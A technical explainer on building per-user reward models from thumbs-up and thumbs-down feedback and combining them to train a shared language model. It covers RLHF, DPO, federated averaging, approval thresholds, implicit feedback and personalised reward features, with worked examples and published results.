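# Combining per-user reward models built from yes-or-no feedback to align a shared language model

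## The idea and the background it needs

A language model writes text by predicting it one word at a time. Companies that run such models as chatbots often place thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and use the clicks to improve the model. The simplest method is to pool all users' clicks and learn one standard of quality from them. Alternatively, developers can build a separate reward model for each user, which predicts whether that user will approve of an answer, then combine the reward models and use the result to train a single language model for everyone.

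For example, a user named Ana asks a chatbot how to remove limescale from a kettle. She gets six paragraphs when she wanted two lines, so she presses thumbs-down. Her click then goes through five steps.

1. Ana judges the output. Her click is yes-or-no feedback: approval or disapproval of a single output, with no second output beside it.
2. A reward model learns her judgements. A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a number that predicts how much people will like the output. A per-user reward model predicts the judgements of one person. After enough clicks, Ana's should give low scores to long-winded household advice that she has never seen.
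3. The operator joins Ana's reward model with those of other users. The result is a combined reward, one score for each output.
4. The operator trains the shared language model, the one text generator that all users receive, until outputs with a high combined reward become more likely.
5. Ana and the other users judge what the new model writes, and the chain starts again. The new model writes differently from the old one, so the reward models now have to score outputs unlike those they learned from.

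In symbols, $u$ stands for a user, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an output. The score that user $u$'s reward model gives to output $y$ for prompt $x$ is $r_u(x,y)$. Each user also has a weight $w_u$, and the weights add up to one. The simplest combined reward is a weighted average:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_u w_u\, r_u(x,y)$$

Suppose Ana's model gives the kettle answer −2 and another user's model gives it +1. If the two users count equally, the combined reward is the average of the two scores, −0.5. Other formulas are possible, and the choice of formula matters most when users disagree.

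### Training a language model on one reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an output gives the probability of the whole output, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Developers first fit these probabilities to a very large body of existing text. The model learns from this which words tend to follow which, but not whether Ana wanted two lines or six paragraphs.

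Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds such judgements afterwards. In the standard form, described in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), annotators see a prompt with two outputs and pick the better one. Much of the literature, including the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), calls this pairwise choice a "binary preference", which readers can easily mistake for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers then fit one reward model to everybody's choices.

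The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers output $y^+$ to output $y^-$ depend on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. Pairwise choices therefore rank outputs without showing which ones are good enough. A yes or a no carries different information about that.

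Next comes the training of the language model itself. It generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Left unchecked, this could pull the model far from ordinary language, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

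The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model finds a short and a long answer equally likely, and the short one scores one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the trained model prefers the short answer by about 7 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$, by about 22,000 to 1. Halpern and colleagues conclude that small aggregation errors in the reward can grow large in the finished language model. With a combined reward, a modest change in the weights $w_u$ can therefore almost completely determine which users' taste the shared model follows.

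Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two outputs for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Developers can therefore put the language model's own probabilities where the scores stood and minimise

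$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Each training step raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the reference model. The cancellation needs two outputs for the same prompt, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that in practice most users rate single responses. *KTO* (2024) introduced a later method that trains directly on single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. DPO can still be used in the last stage. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several outputs per prompt, used a jointly trained preference model to pick the better of each pair, and ran DPO on those choices.

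### Federated averaging

Everything so far assumes that the developer holds the feedback. Federated learning is training in which the data stay with the participants, called clients, and only model updates or scores travel to a central server. A client may be one person's phone or an organisation with its own records. The classic procedure is federated averaging (FedAvg), which repeats three operations:

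- Broadcast: the server picks some clients and sends them the current model.
- Local training: each client adjusts its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps.
- Weighted average: the clients return their adjusted copies, and the server averages them, parameter by parameter, into the next version.

When every client takes part, the new model is $\phi = \sum_u w_u \phi_u$, where $\phi_u$ is the list of parameters that client $u$ sends back. Wu and colleagues ran 500 such rounds, with five or ten clients per round and 30 local training steps per client.

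FedAvg works for any kind of model. Clients can use it to train copies of the language model or, as in several federated systems, copies of a reward model. The formula resembles the weighted average of scores above, but it averages the models' parameters. Averaging reward models this way produces a single reward model that no longer contains Ana's as a separate part.

### Other reasons to use several reward models

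Developers also train several reward models for purposes other than telling users apart, such as measuring different qualities of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a study based on Meta's chatbot, uses one model to predict whether a user will give an answer a "Love" reaction, another to predict which answer expert annotators find more helpful, and a third to detect harmful text. The Love model learned from a million examples labelled only by whether they received the reaction, so it closely resembles a thumbs-up model, but it pools all users. Combining the three models therefore determines how much safety counts against popularity, but not whose preferences should prevail when users disagree about which answers they love.

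Developers also build ensembles, sets of reward models trained on the same people's data, to reduce error. The members differ only through chance differences in training. If one has a flaw that the language model could exploit to earn undeserved points, the others may not share it, so their average is a safer guide. Disagreement within an ensemble is therefore a sign of error, whereas Ana's model and her neighbour's may disagree because the two people have different preferences. Wu and colleagues combine both purposes in one system. They group clients with similar preferences, train one preference model per group, and let the groups vote, hoping to respect differences between clients and make the vote harder to exploit.

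### Why keep users' models separate, and what it costs

One motive is privacy. Wu and colleagues argue that prompts and preferences are sensitive, that most users will not share them, and that training on them without explicit consent may break European or Californian law. If the reward model learns on Ana's phone, she does not have to upload her questions, though what the phone sends may still reveal something about her.

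Pooling also hides minorities. Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable, so it treats conflicting choices as noisy measurements of a single truth. Suppose 70% of all choices favour short answers. A single Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of about 0.85 points fits this equally well whether every user picks the short answer 70% of the time or 70 users in 100 always pick it and 30 never do. Only per-user records can distinguish the two cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example of an even split: one user prefers a formal response, another prefers a casual one, and a shared reward scores the two about the same, which satisfies neither user. A plain average of two separate reward models would produce the same tie. Separate models preserve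 the disagreement, but this helps only if the rule for combining them uses it.

Separate reward models are also useful on their own. A chatbot could write ten answers to Ana's question and show her the one with the highest $r_u(x,y)$ under her reward model, without changing the shared language model. Some systems train both common and personal reward models. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), clients train a common reward model by federated averaging, and each then tunes a copy on its own choices.

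Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, point out that one person's data may be too limited to support an accurate model, and that someone must still merge the models into one. The first problem is severe, since Meta's Love model had a million examples and a user who gave one thumbs-up or thumbs-down a day would supply 365 a year. Park and colleagues address it by having all users share one learned description of outputs, so that each person's data need only determine a short list of personal weights. *PerSPL* (2026) adds to each user's few labels by having a personal model label more responses from a shared pool and keeping only its high-confidence labels.

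Combining the reward models brings back part of the original problem. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) warns that when clients want different things, a single global evaluator may be wrong for all of them. If half the users want two-line answers and half want six paragraphs, a carelessly combined reward could favour three paragraphs, which would suit neither group.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

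Published work mostly tests parts of this idea. A search up to October 2026 found no experiment that combines per-user reward models, yes-or-no labels and the training of an open-ended text generator. One obstacle is that large preference datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per labeller, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes. With an anonymous dataset, a researcher can't tell which clicks were Ana's.

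Developers who use real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback have tended to pool it across users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a single good-or-bad classifier trained on 94,428 such reactions from ordinary users. Work that keeps the reward models separate differs from Ana's case in its labels or its participants. In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each client trains its own reward model and a router selects among them to train one shared model, but the feedback consists of pairwise choices and the model handles images as well as text. *APPA* (2026) is also close to Ana's case, since a server combines rewards and trains one language model on them, but those rewards come from groups and concern preferences among fixed answer options.

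In two experiments, researchers selected text by predicting individual people's reactions and combining the predictions. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements on a political question. A single reward model then predicted each group member's agreement with each candidate, using that person's written opinion as an extra input, and the group saw the candidate with the best combined score. Ratings ran from one to seven. More than 70% of the time, people preferred these statements to those from a model that was only prompted.

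The other experiment used Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) generated 100 candidate notes per post, predicted how a random jury of real raters would vote on each, and kept the best. Participants found the chosen notes more helpful 61.5% of the time than summaries the same language model wrote without the selection step. That comparison isolates the gain from selection, although selection also included a filter for neutral wording. The experiment did not train the language model on the votes.

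Community Notes is also the nearest thing to the full chain in use. Its scoring formula contains a very small model of every rater. As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, it predicts a rating as

$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, $i_u$ is rater $u$'s own readiness to do so, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's score, and it is high only if people who usually disagree both like the note. Li and colleagues proposed training a reward model to predict the ratings of diverse kinds of users, combining the predictions into an expected $i_n$, and using that number as the reward for a language model. They did not run the experiment.

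A year later, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, described a working system that writes notes partly with a version of the Grok language model given extra training on Community Notes data. Human raters judge every note the system submits, so the loop closes as in the fifth step. In June 2026 the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status. But Miller and colleagues say only that the training draws on what people previously found helpful, and do not specify a reward or a rule for combining raters' judgments. The system also has a second, ordinary Grok writer and several filters that discard weak drafts, and the published results do not separate the effects of these parts from the effect of the training.

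## What a yes or a no tells a learner

Ana's thumbs-down depends on two things: how much she likes the six paragraphs, and how much she has to like an answer before she approves of it. A simple model of her click contains both:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_u(x,y) - t_u}{s_u}\right)$$

Here $r_u(x,y)$ is how much user $u$ likes the output, which her reward model should estimate. The approval threshold $t_u$ is the level of liking at which she is equally likely to say yes or no. The noise scale $s_u$ describes how inconsistent her answers are. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with the threshold in place of a rival output's score.

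A learner that sees only her clicks can recover the fraction but not the liking, threshold and noise scale separately. Adding ten points to both the liking and the threshold, or doubling all three numbers, leaves every probability unchanged. Suppose a strict user likes an answer (+2) but approves only of answers above +3, while a lenient user dislikes it (−2) but approves of anything above −1. With a noise scale of one, both say yes 27% of the time, and a learner couldn't tell them apart however many more clicks it saw on that answer. Putting two users' scores on one scale therefore needs an assumption beyond the click data.

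Within one user's feedback the problem is smaller. If Ana's threshold and noise stay constant, the fraction ranks outputs by how much she likes them, and its sign shows which ones are good enough for her. But her threshold may not stay constant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) works through the standard rule for a yes-or-no decision under uncertainty, which is to act when the probability of being right exceeds $c_{FP}/(c_{FP}+c_{FN})$, where $c_{FP}$ is the loss from a wrong yes and $c_{FN}$ the loss from a wrong no. If accepting a bad answer would be four times as bad for Ana as rejecting a good one, she should approve only when she is more than 80% sure. By this rule, she may be stricter about medicines, where a bad answer can do more harm, than about kettles.

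Gans also argues for training a model to predict probabilities first and applying thresholds afterwards, because rounding too early discards information that a later decision may need. The argument holds only under certain conditions, including that the decision-maker can use a probability properly. It is a reason for per-user reward models to pass on "Ana would approve with probability 0.6" rather than a bare yes.

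### What changes when Ana compares two outputs

If Ana chooses between two outputs with the same liking and the same noise, the threshold cancels:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{(r_u(x,y^+) - t_u) - (r_u(x,y^-) - t_u)}{s_u}\right) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)}{s_u}\right)$$

A strict and a lenient user who have the same tastes now give the same answers, but their choices no longer show whether either output is good enough for them.

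In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) calculated how much harder ranking becomes when the threshold does not cancel. In their model, all users agree on the order of $n$ items, each user has an unknown threshold, and nobody makes mistakes. The first user splits the items into two bins, and later users split those bins further. Two items can be told apart only when some user's threshold falls between them. The number of users needed for a near-perfect ranking grows with $n^2$, whereas sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. For 1,000 outputs, ignoring constant factors, that is a million users against about 10,000 comparisons. Ranking takes even more users when the thresholds lie in a different range from the scores, for instance when nearly every output passes nearly everyone's threshold.

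The same reasoning limits a learner even more when the feedback comes from one person. If Ana had a fixed threshold and no noise, her clicks would only sort outputs into two bins. Any finer grading in her reward model has to come from her inconsistency. An answer she would approve of 95% of the time must lie further above her threshold than one she would approve of 60% of the time. But Ana rarely judges the same answer twice, so a learner can estimate these percentages only by pooling her judgments of similar answers.

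A second approval button might help. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, studied reward models that predict both an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$ for each output. They proved that pairwise choices fix neither the level of the rewards nor their scale, but that yes-or-no labels at two known thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, fix both. Their model uses the normal distribution in place of the sigmoid. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores that correspond to the shares of yes at each threshold, then

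$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose an output passes a threshold of 0 in 84% of cases and a threshold of 1 in 50%. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so both the reward and the spread are 1. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds themselves. Real users with buttons for "acceptable" and "excellent" would each decide where those marks lie. Setting the marks at 0 and 1 for everybody would assume that all users are equally strict.

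### How much a no rules out

A no also carries less information the more answers there are to choose from. Suppose exactly one of $K$ equally likely answers is right. Identifying it takes $\log_2 K$ bits. A no to one answer leaves $K-1$ candidates, so it supplies

$$\log_2 K - \log_2 (K-1) = -\log_2\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) \text{ bits}$$

With two answers that is 1 bit, because a no to one identifies the other. With twenty it is 0.074 bits.

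In *Federated Learning with Noisy User Feedback*, Sharma, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment with a model that classified texts instead of writing them. They used one dataset with two possible labels and another with twenty. SST-2 contains phrases from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and 20 Newsgroups contains articles labelled by topic. The researchers trained a seed classifier on 1% of the training data and sent it to 15 simulated clients. There it predicted a label for each local text, and a simulated user approved or disapproved. After a yes, the client trained on the predicted label as if it were the true one. A no produced a complementary label, which records only that the text does not belong to the predicted class. Federated averaging combined the clients' classifiers into one.

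To learn from complementary labels, the clients used a table of the seed model's typical mistakes. If the model often labelled articles on motorcycles as "autos", a no to "autos" raised the probability of "motorcycles" more than that of an unrelated topic.

Sharma and colleagues first measured how reliable such feedback is. They showed predicted labels to crowdworkers, 40 for 20 Newsgroups and 50 for SST-2, and asked whether each label was accurate. The workers' feedback was wrong 33.9% of the time on 20 Newsgroups and 27.1% on SST-2. Two numbers per user describe these errors:

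$$\gamma = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{correct label}), \qquad \delta = P(\text{no} \mid \text{wrong label})$$

On average, $\gamma$ was 0.79 and $\delta$ was 0.55 for 20 Newsgroups, and 0.76 and 0.70 for SST-2. So the workers were better at confirming right labels than at rejecting wrong ones, especially where topics overlapped. The simulated users with noisy feedback had the same error rates as the workers. Accuracy after training, in per cent, was as follows:

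| Training signal | 20 Newsgroups (20 classes) | SST-2 (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed model only | 59.1 | 77.4 |
| Model's own predictions, no feedback | 60.8 | 77.3 |
| Noisy yes and no | 65.0 | 85.2 |
| Perfect yes only | 70.4 | 83.8 |
| Perfect yes and no | 75.1 | 88.6 |
| Full labels | 82.1 | 89.1 |

Even noisy feedback clearly beat none, and when feedback was perfect, learning from the noes as well as the yeses added nearly five points on both datasets. Perfect feedback almost matched full labels on SST-2 but fell seven points short on 20 Newsgroups. The bit calculation explains much of this difference, since a no reveals the true label when there are two classes but leaves nineteen candidates when there are twenty. The gap also grew because the seed model was wrong more often on 20 Newsgroups, on about 41% of its predictions against 23% on SST-2, so more of the feedback consisted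 of noes.

### Careless, lenient and contrary users

In the threshold model, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ describe how often a user says yes at two levels of liking, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. If $\gamma + \delta = 1$, the user approves of correct and wrong labels equally often, so the clicks carry no information. Sharma and colleagues tried three such combinations (0.7 and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7), and accuracy on both datasets stayed within 1.6 points of the seed model's.

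They also simulated populations in which every user had the same habit. Users who almost always said yes brought accuracy to 61.0% on 20 Newsgroups and 77.2% on SST-2, about the same as when the model trained on its own predictions without feedback. Users who almost always said no brought it to only 58.9% and 74.1%, because most of the labels they rejected were correct. Adversarial users, who mostly approved wrong labels and rejected right ones, lowered accuracy to 55.9% and 64.9%. When the users' habits were copied from randomly drawn crowdworkers, accuracy was 65.4% and 85.6%.

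Some paid workers in the pilot said yes to nearly everything, and others said no to nearly everything. Neither habit requires bad intent, so deliberately false feedback is a separate problem. A learner that pools all clicks takes each one at face value, but one with a separate model of each user can learn that a yes from someone who always says yes means little. Sharma and colleagues suggested weighting clients by reliability along these lines, but left it to future work.

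Every text in their setting had a true label, so the researchers could count a user's errors. A chatbot has no true labels for Ana's taste for short answers, so a no that she pressed by mistake looks the same as a no from a demanding reader.

### Why text needs a reward model that generalises

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. If all those tokens were equally likely and only one was right, a no would give about 0.00003 bits of information, and at that rate it would take about 35,000 noes to get one bit. A yes would give 15.6 bits, but a random guess would be right only once in 50,000 attempts on average. Ana judges whole answers, and the number of possible 100-token answers is 50,000 to the power of 100.

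Real conditions are more favorable than this, because a trained language model concentrates on a few plausible tokens and many different answers would satisfy Ana. If she approves of about half of what she sees, each click carries close to one bit, the most a yes-or-no label can carry on average. But that bit is about one particular text, which the model will probably never write again. If training only made those exact six paragraphs less likely, the model would answer Ana's next question with six slightly different ones.

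Ana's click becomes useful when it changes the scores of outputs she hasn't seen. A reward model represents outputs by features such as length, tone and subject, so one "no" lowers the scores of similar outputs. A single click doesn't show whether the length, the tone or a factual mistake annoyed her. If she later approves of a two-line answer about coffee stains, length becomes the more likely reason for her "no". Once the reward model has learned this, it can score thousands of new outputs without more feedback from Ana. It can also generalise wrongly, for instance by lowering the score of every answer about kettles.

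### Silence as a third response

Most of the time Ana presses neither button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined the logs of 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Of roughly 36,000 turns, about 200 received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That is 0.6% of turns, or about one click per person every four months. Strong praise is rarer still. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a Love reaction.

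It is tempting to count silence as a no. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, show what goes wrong, using the example of a user who may or may not copy an answer. The learner sees a copy only if the user likes the answer and also bothers to act. If $p$ is the chance that she likes an answer and $a$ the chance that she acts, independently of whether she likes it, then

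$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{1 - p\,a}$$

Suppose Ana likes 80% of the answers she gets and never acts on the ones she dislikes. If she acts on 5% of the answers she likes, she still likes 79% of those she doesn't act on, so a learner can infer almost nothing from her silence. If she acts on 90% of the answers she likes, the figure falls to 29%, and her silence suggests that she disliked the answer. The chance of acting also varies with the task. Users often copy a good factual answer but seldom copy a remark from a casual chat, even one they enjoyed.

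Wang and colleagues trained two predictors, one for whether a user likes an answer and one for how likely the user is to give feedback. They tested the method on three datasets with known ratings, from which they artificially deleted feedback. A predictor that treated silence as a no explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true labels, while the two-predictor method explained 31%, 52% and 79%. On one dataset, the method's advantage shrank from about 65 percentage points to 10 as the share of liked answers that received feedback rose from 10% to 90%.

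These gains are encouraging, but the researchers generated the missing feedback by the same rule that their method assumes. Their proof that the method is unbiased also requires correct estimates of how the answers without feedback divide between liked and disliked. Copy counts alone can be used to estimate only the product $p \times a$. A user who likes 80% of answers and copies 5% of those produces as many copies as one who likes 40% and copies 10% of those. Estimating $p$ and $a$ separately requires further assumptions or asking users some direct questions.

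A thumbs-down button lets users give a definite no, but it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose Ana likes 80% of the answers, and clicks on 1% of those she likes and 10% of those she dislikes. Only about 29% of her clicks will be positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people who give thumbs feedback are self-selected and may click mostly on very good or very bad exchanges.

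Meta's Love model was trained to predict users' reactions to a chatbot, with silence treated as a no. Such a model learns when people react, which overlaps only partly with what they like. Reactions were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as a friendly goodbye. They rarely left one on a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data hardly helped.

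A user who never clicks yes or no provides no data for training their reward model, so a combined reward built from clicks represents only the users who click.

### Signals that users give without clicking

When users don't click a thumbs up or down, their next message can still show whether they liked the response. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the sentiment of each follow-up prompt and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had thumbs. The model's ratings agreed with those of human readers in 75% of the cases checked. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports the same imbalance in public chat logs, where manual annotations show frequent negative feedback in later turns and little praise.

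A user who complains in words can also say what to do instead, which a bare no can't convey. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of nearly 89,000 conversations, of which GPT-4 had marked about 12% as dissatisfied and 5% as satisfied. It gave its language model the conversation, including the user's complaint, had it write a new answer, and ran DPO with the new answer as preferred and the original as rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. No user confirmed that any particular new answer was better than the original, so the method assumes that it was.

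Mouse and eye movements can also signal a preference. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 crowdworkers as they questioned chatbots and judged the answers. People tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read it to the end. On 695 pairwise choices, reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training, was right 53% of the time. A classifier that used reading behaviour reached 64%.

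That last figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues used all the data, including the test cases, to select the 50 most useful features. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. The selected features gave 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data, so the mouse data mattered more. Much of its value came from long answers, which readers have to scroll through. Giving the classifier the identity of each of the five most active users did not improve it, so the study offers no evidence that separate models of people's reading habits would do better.

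Recording where people look and point also intrudes on them far more than a button does, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might do it without consent. The researchers' classifier also needs a record of someone reading the answer, so it can't score the many unread answers that a language model produces during reinforcement learning. Reading behaviour can supply extra labels for Ana, but her reward model still has to learn from the words of the answers.

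## Building a reward model for one user from few judgements

Even a small reward model has hundreds of millions of parameters, while one user may supply ten or twenty labels. Many parameter settings fit so few labels equally well, and most of them predict badly on new outputs. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each simulated user. These models predicted poorly and needed about 25 times as much data from each user to match a method that shared parameters between users.

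Practical methods therefore learn most of the reward model from many people and only a small part from Ana. Her part can be a list of weights, a position among typical users, a few steps of extra training or a description of her. All the experiments in this section used pairwise choices for training, so they are only indirect evidence about thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

### Shared features and personal weights

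In the simplest design, a neural network reads a prompt and an output and returns a short list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, called features. One feature might measure brevity and another friendliness, but developers don't have to pick them. The network learns whichever features best explain the choices of many raters. All users share this network, and each user has a personal list of weights, $\mathbf{w}_u$, with one weight per feature:

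$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{w}_u \cdot f(x,y) = \sum_j w_{u,j}\, f_j(x,y)$$

The bold $\mathbf{w}_u$ describes a user's taste, while the plain $w_u$ from the first section is a single number that sets how much the user counts in the combined reward.

Developers train the network and each user's weights together on data that record who made each choice. For a new user, they freeze the network and fit only that person's weights. Since the features are now fixed, this is ordinary logistic regression, which a computer solves almost instantly.

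Suppose a new user, Ben, has judged five answers. The network supplies two features: brevity (+1 for a short answer, −1 for a long one) and friendliness (+1 for a friendly answer, −1 for a plain one). Ben said yes to a short friendly answer and a short plain one. He said no to two long friendly answers and a long plain one. To keep the example small, his approval threshold is zero and his noise scale is one, so

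$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2)$$

The plain fit adjusts the weights to maximize the probability of Ben's five labels. With a brevity weight of 1 and a friendliness weight of 0, each label has a probability of 73%, and the joint probability of all five is 21%. A brevity weight of 3 raises the joint probability to 78%. A larger brevity weight always fits better, so there is no finite estimate. After five clicks, the predicted probability that Ben approves of any short answer would approach 100%.

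A penalty prevents this. The average user in this example has the weights $\bar{\mathbf{w}} = (0.2,\ 0.8)$, caring little about brevity and liking friendly answers. The penalised fit minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log P(\text{label}_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{w} - \bar{\mathbf{w}} \rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull towards the average. With $\lambda = 1$, Ben's weights come out as 1.33 for brevity and 0.32 for friendliness. The predicted chances of a yes are:

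| Answer | Average user | Ben, no penalty | Ben, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, friendly | 73% | near 100% | 84% |
| Short, plain | 35% | near 100% | 73% |
| Long, friendly | 65% | near 0% | 27% |
| Long, plain | 27% | near 0% | 16% |

Ben's labels are clear evidence that he likes short answers but weak evidence about friendliness, because both of the friendly answers he rejected were also long. His friendliness weight therefore comes mostly from the population average. If the penalty pulled the weights towards zero instead, they would be 1.17 for shortness and −0.12 for friendliness, and the model would predict a slight dislike of friendly answers. With fifty labels in the same proportions and the pull towards the average restored, the weights would be 2.89 and 0.08, because Ben's labels would then affect them more than the average does.

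### How well the weights transfer to new users

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this design on simulated users. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different users. The reward model was not given these features and had to learn its own from the users' choices. With ten choices from each of 500 users who were not in the training data, it predicted about 70% of their preferences on the test set. Thirty choices were enough for it to adapt well, and further choices helped only slightly.

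The same study shows why the data must record who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model on everyone's choices anonymously, then refitted its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than one with no personalisation, apparently because training on anonymous choices had not produced the features on which people differ. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general language models from 2024, performed at chance when given the same ten choices in their prompt.

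Barreto and colleagues also worked out how best to spread a budget of labels. For a large number $m$ of raters who give $n$ labels each, the gap between a reward model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in error among one rater's choices, $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variation between raters, and $g$ depends on how certain the guarantee has to be. More labels from the same people shrink only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. If the two variances are equal, one label from each of 10,000 people gives a bound about seven times smaller than 100 labels from each of 100 people. This favours products with many users who each click occasionally. But the formula applies to a reward model fixed in advance, so it doesn't show that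 one label per person is enough to learn the features on which people differ.

Shenfeld and colleagues used the same weighted sum in their method, reward factorisation (PReF). They arrange the training data in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of outputs, and factor it into personal weights and shared features. For a new user, the program repeatedly selects the pair whose answer should narrow down the weights the most. Fifteen pairs selected this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Their penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, unlike the penalty in Ben's example.

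They then tested the method on 28 volunteers, using the first 15 of each volunteer's 30 choices to fit the weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared a default GPT-4o answer with one adapted to the fitted weights, and preferred the adapted one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features, which came from simulated users, therefore transferred at least partly to real ones. But the volunteers never compared these answers with ones adapted to somebody else's taste, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from fitting the right person.

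### Blends of typical users

Another approach describes each person as a blend of typical users. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, place outputs and users in the same abstract space. In one version of their method, a user likes an output more the closer it lies to that user's ideal point $a_u$, which is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes:

$$a_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{u,k}\, p_k, \qquad v_{u,k} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k v_{u,k} = 1$$

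Everyone's data determine the prototypes $p_k$, so a new user's choices only have to determine the blend $v_u$. Chen and colleagues proved that, given enough other users, the number of choices needed from each user grows roughly with $K$, the number of prototypes. In the best earlier guarantee, which didn't use prototypes, that number grew with the dimension of the language model's text representations, which is usually far larger than $K$.

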